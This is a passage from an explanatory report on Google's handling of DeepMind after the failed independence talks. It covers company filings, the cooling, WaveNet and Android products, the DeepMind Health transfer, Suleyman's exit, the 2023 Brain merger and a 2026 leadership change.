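The register also lists two companies formed on 30 August 2019, the year after the term sheet, during the later, poorly documented part of the talks.

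Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* lists DeepMind Holdings Limited as the controlling company of the existing business, DeepMind Technologies, from 4 November 2019. DeepMind Holdings owns DeepMind Technologies through a single share, and Alphabet remains the ultimate owner.

The other company, DeepMind Labs Limited, had no shares. Menna's *DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED*, a copy of register data, describes it as a private company limited by guarantee, the legal form the founders had wanted since late 2016. Its first directors were Paul Manicle, a financial controller in Dublin, and Kenneth Yi, a lawyer who gave Google's California headquarters as his address. None of DeepMind's founders was a director.

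On 12 July 2021, less than three months after Hassabis told the staff that the talks were over, Manicle and Yi resigned from DeepMind Labs. Valentine Bohan, a business executive in Dublin, replaced them the same day, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND LABS LIMITED (12182055)*. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED (12181850)* lists no resignations at the holding company. DeepMind Labs later went into liquidation and no longer exists. It may have been solvent, because Companies House also records solvent liquidations under the heading "insolvency".

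DeepMind Labs may have been a shell for the independent organisation that the founders wanted, but the filings don't establish this. Its name, legal form and dates fit that purpose, and if it was such a shell, Google was still preparing for some kind of separation in 2019. However, the register lists its business only as research and development in natural sciences and engineering, and companies use the guarantee form for many kinds of nonprofit work. The change of directors may also have been routine, since Bohan later joined the board of DeepMind Technologies as well.

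## What Google did with DeepMind's teams and products

Pichai told DeepMind in 2016 that AI mattered too much to Google's core business for the laboratory to become an Alphabet company. One way to check that explanation is to look at what Google did with DeepMind's work. Google's takeover of a DeepMind team in 2018 may have followed the same policy that led it to refuse independence, but that doesn't mean the takeover caused the refusal.

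### Products DeepMind built for Google

A DeepMind team called DeepMind for Google put the laboratory's research into Google's products. DeepMind (2018) announced the team's first features for Android phones in May 2018. By then, the laboratory had also worked on data centre cooling, Google Play recommendations and the voice of Google Assistant.

The cooling project is the best known of these. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how it worked. Engineers trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict how efficiently a data centre would run under different settings. Other networks forecast temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend anything unsafe. In a test at a working data centre, the recommendations cut the energy used for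 cooling by 40%.

Hodson wrote that DeepMind said it had cut Google's whole energy bill by 40%, but Evans and Gao claimed much less. By their figures, the saving was 15% of the overhead, which is the energy a data centre uses for everything except its computers. In an efficient data centre, the computers use most of the energy. If a data centre uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units its computers use, a 15% cut saves 1.8 units out of 112, or about 1.6% of the total, which is still a lot of money for a company with millions of servers.

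Even so, some insiders told Hodson that DeepMind's boasts were overblown. Google had been using algorithms to run its data centres efficiently since before DeepMind existed, and one Google employee thought DeepMind mainly wanted publicity, so that it could claim to add value within Alphabet. Evans and Gao's own account partly supports these critics. Google had started applying machine learning to its data centres two years earlier, and DeepMind's researchers had joined only a few months before. The test compared results with the system on and off, so the 40% may include gains from Google's earlier work.

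DeepMind's contribution to speech is clearer. Its WaveNet model generates a voice by producing the sound wave one sample at a time, and the first version was far too slow for a consumer product. A year later the team had made it 1,000 times faster, according to *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* (van den Oord and Walters, 2017). Google began using it for the Assistant's American English and Japanese voices in October 2017. Listeners rated the quality of the main English voice 4.35 out of 5, compared with 4.19 for the best alternative and 4.67 for human speech.

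The Android features were more modest. Adaptive Battery predicts which apps someone will use in the next few hours and saves power on the rest, and Adaptive Brightness learns how bright a person likes the screen. A manager told VentureBeat that the Android team started exploring these ideas shortly before it released Android Oreo in August 2017. That was the year Pichai offered to let DeepMind's research side leave Google and keep the applied side.

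These projects give Pichai's argument some support, since Google was putting DeepMind's AI into several of its main products during the talks. But when he first made the argument, in November 2016, WaveNet was still a research prototype and the Android work had not begun, so he must have been thinking mostly about what DeepMind might do later. DeepMind also set its own research agenda, which suggests that Google didn't need day-to-day control to benefit from its work. Google did benefit from owning DeepMind, because an independent laboratory could have charged more, turned projects down or sold the same voices to Apple.

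### The transfer of DeepMind Health

Google took over DeepMind's health care team as well as its kidney-injury app, Streams. DeepMind had built Streams with the Royal Free London, a group of National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. The app contained no AI. It ran an NHS formula on patients' test results, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams*.

To test the app, the Royal Free gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In July 2017 the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled that the hospital group had failed to comply with data-protection law, partly because it had not told patients enough about the test. The ICO required the group to establish a proper legal basis for the project and commission an audit, according to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017). It ruled against the Royal Free, not DeepMind, because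 the hospitals controlled the data and DeepMind only processed it for them. DeepMind still admitted, in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, that it had underestimated both the rules on patient data and people's fears about a large technology company working in health.

Suleyman had tried to calm those fears in 2016. According to ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division*, he said that DeepMind "operates autonomously from Google" and would "at no stage" link patient data with Google's accounts, products or services.

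On 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018), in *Scaling Streams with Google*, called the move a major milestone. They wrote that they had sold DeepMind in 2014 partly to use Google's experience of building products for billions of people, and that Google's new head of health, David Feinberg, would speed up the work. The team would stay in London, and hospitals would keep control of their data. DeepMind would continue its medical research.

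Hodson learned from freedom-of-information requests that hospitals had only three days' notice. DeepMind told him that it had kept the notice short for the sake of transparency but wouldn't say when discussions about the move had started. People close to the health team told him that the takeover had angered its employees and that more of them planned to leave.

Julia Powles, a legal scholar at New York University, called the announcement "trust demolition" because DeepMind had repeatedly promised never to connect patients' data to Google. Dominic King replied that the contracts had not moved "at this stage" and would not move without the hospitals' consent, according to Computer Weekly's *DeepMind won’t share patient data with Google ‘at this stage’*. DeepMind later added that Streams becoming a Google service did not entitle Google to use the data for its other products. That safeguard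 was reasonable but narrower than Suleyman's promise, which had ruled out any link between patient data and Google's products, soon to include Streams.

The transfer took another ten months. In September 2019, DeepMind (2019) announced that the team had joined Google Health and would keep working with three NHS hospital groups that used Streams, including the Royal Free. Its research partnerships with Moorfields Eye Hospital, University College London Hospitals and the US Department of Veterans Affairs would also continue under Google Health. Google thus gained the team and its partnerships as well as the app, while DeepMind kept its work on basic science, such as protein folding.

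The result looks a lot like Google's half of the split that Pichai offered in 2017, except that Google kept the research side too. *Google is absorbing DeepMind's health care unit* (pbokelly, 2018) quotes an article in which The Verge interpreted the takeover as a sign that Google wanted to get more out of its purchase. Another, more ordinary explanation is that selling software to hospitals and supporting it takes staff that a research laboratory doesn't have, and Google was bringing its scattered health projects together at the time.

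It isn't clear whether Google decided on the transfer before or after the 2018 term sheet failed, so nobody can tell from the dates alone whether one led to the other. Google's enthusiasm for health also didn't last. In June 2021 it moved more than 130 health employees to its search and Fitbit divisions, MobiHealthNews reported, and it shut Streams down soon afterwards. It seems very unlikely that Google refused DeepMind independence in order to keep this business.

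The episode is better evidence for the founders' side of the argument. Google legally needed the hospitals' consent to move their contracts. Suleyman's statement that DeepMind operated autonomously gave DeepMind no legal right to refuse Google's decisions. It described how Google was treating the laboratory in 2016, which Google could change at any time.

### Suleyman's exit

Suleyman, the founder who had led DeepMind's health work, went on leave while the transfer was still under way. Bloomberg reported his leave on 21 August 2019, and DeepMind said he was taking time out after ten hectic years. A month later, Business Insider's *Google is finally absorbing a healthcare business* still described the reasons for his leave as unclear.

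In 2021, news reports revealed an inquiry into Suleyman's management. DeepMind had put him on leave in July 2019 after employees complained of bullying and public humiliation, and at least two incidents had reportedly led to confidential settlements of more than $150,000 each, according to Tech Brew's *After DeepMind’s cofounder was placed on leave for bullying, Google promoted him*. Suleyman later apologised, saying he had "really screwed up" and set unreasonable expectations, according to Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm*.

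In December 2019 Suleyman, one of the founders who had asked for independent oversight, became a Google vice-president for AI policy, two levels below Pichai. Tech Brew reported that he also got a seat on the Advanced Technology Review Council, the Google body that would oversee DeepMind's work after the talks failed. He left Google in early 2022 to join Greylock, the venture capital firm where Hoffman was a partner. In an interview with Hoffman, he said he wasn't sure anyone could call his experiments with oversight boards and charters "definitely successful".

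There is little evidence that Google wanted Suleyman out of DeepMind because he was pushing for independence. The complaints came from DeepMind's own employees, and the 2018 agreement had collapsed before he went on leave.

His exit weakened the bid. The founders lost their main negotiator, and DeepMind Applied largely dissolved, since its health team had gone to Google and its leader soon followed. The founders also had less to bargain with. In 2017 they could have offered Google the applied work in return for the research group's independence, but by the end of 2019 Google already had most of that work.

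### The merger with Google Brain

Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, two years after the talks ended. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told his staff that the merged laboratory needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify how it made decisions. He wrote that it would build products across Google as well as do research. Pichai similarly said that one team with Google's computing power would make faster progress.

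Hassabis gained some power from the merger. Alba and Love reported that he became chief executive of the combined laboratory, while Jeff Dean, who had led Google's own AI research, moved out of management. In a note, Hassabis also announced a scientific board to oversee the laboratory's research. He, Legg, Dean and two other Google research leaders would choose its members from the teams involved. The note did not mention any independent outsiders, though the founders had once wanted them to have the deciding votes on DeepMind's board.

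In 2023 Alphabet also moved DeepMind from "Other Bets" to its corporate costs in its accounts, because other parts of the company were using the laboratory's technology. The earlier classification conflicts with Pichai's statement that DeepMind was too close to the core business to be a bet. Page, on the other side of the argument inside Google, had reportedly hoped that a spin-out would make Google look more profitable, but it would not have changed Google's published profit if DeepMind's costs were already under "Other Bets" during the talks.

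The merger is weak evidence of why Google refused. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after Hassabis told his staff that the talks were over, and Google's managers declared a "code red" because they feared for the search business. They could not have planned for that in 2016 or 2018, and if Google had always meant to merge its two laboratories, it had no obvious reason to wait until 2023. The merger does show that the refusal turned out to be useful, because Google would have had to persuade an independent DeepMind to join forces, and DeepMind might have worked with a competitor instead.

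### The change of leadership in August 2026

After the merger, the laboratory's main job was building Gemini, the family of AI models that Google uses in search and other products. This brought DeepMind's staff into conflict with Google over military work, which Hassabis had tried to rule out when he sold the company. In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon run Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 Google employees, including senior researchers at DeepMind, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. In May a group of DeepMind's London staff began campaigning for a union to regain some influence. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals with the Pentagon, so an independent DeepMind might have come under the same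 pressure, but its own board would have made the decision.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive, and Google did not appoint another. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, who had worked there for 13 years, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. He also took charge of the Gemini app.

Google presented the change as one that Hassabis wanted. In his message to employees in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role that would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI. Hassabis wrote in his own message that he had decided to hand over daily operations because he felt AGI was close and wanted time for "the big picture". He would also put more effort into Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, which he continued to run.

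Three DeepMind engineers gave Nolan a different account, saying that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence without its own chief executive. One called it a "small step" in a gradual trend, and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied that power was shifting to California and pointed out that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

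Both accounts could be partly true. Hassabis may well have wanted to stop running a product organisation, and Google may have used the opportunity to bring DeepMind closer. Google also had an urgent business reason to intervene, because Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and Google's models had fallen behind competitors at coding. That problem did not exist when Pichai turned the founders down. The engineers' accounts help show how much autonomy DeepMind had left in 2026, but by then, five years after the talks had ended, DeepMind was much larger and made one of Google's main products.
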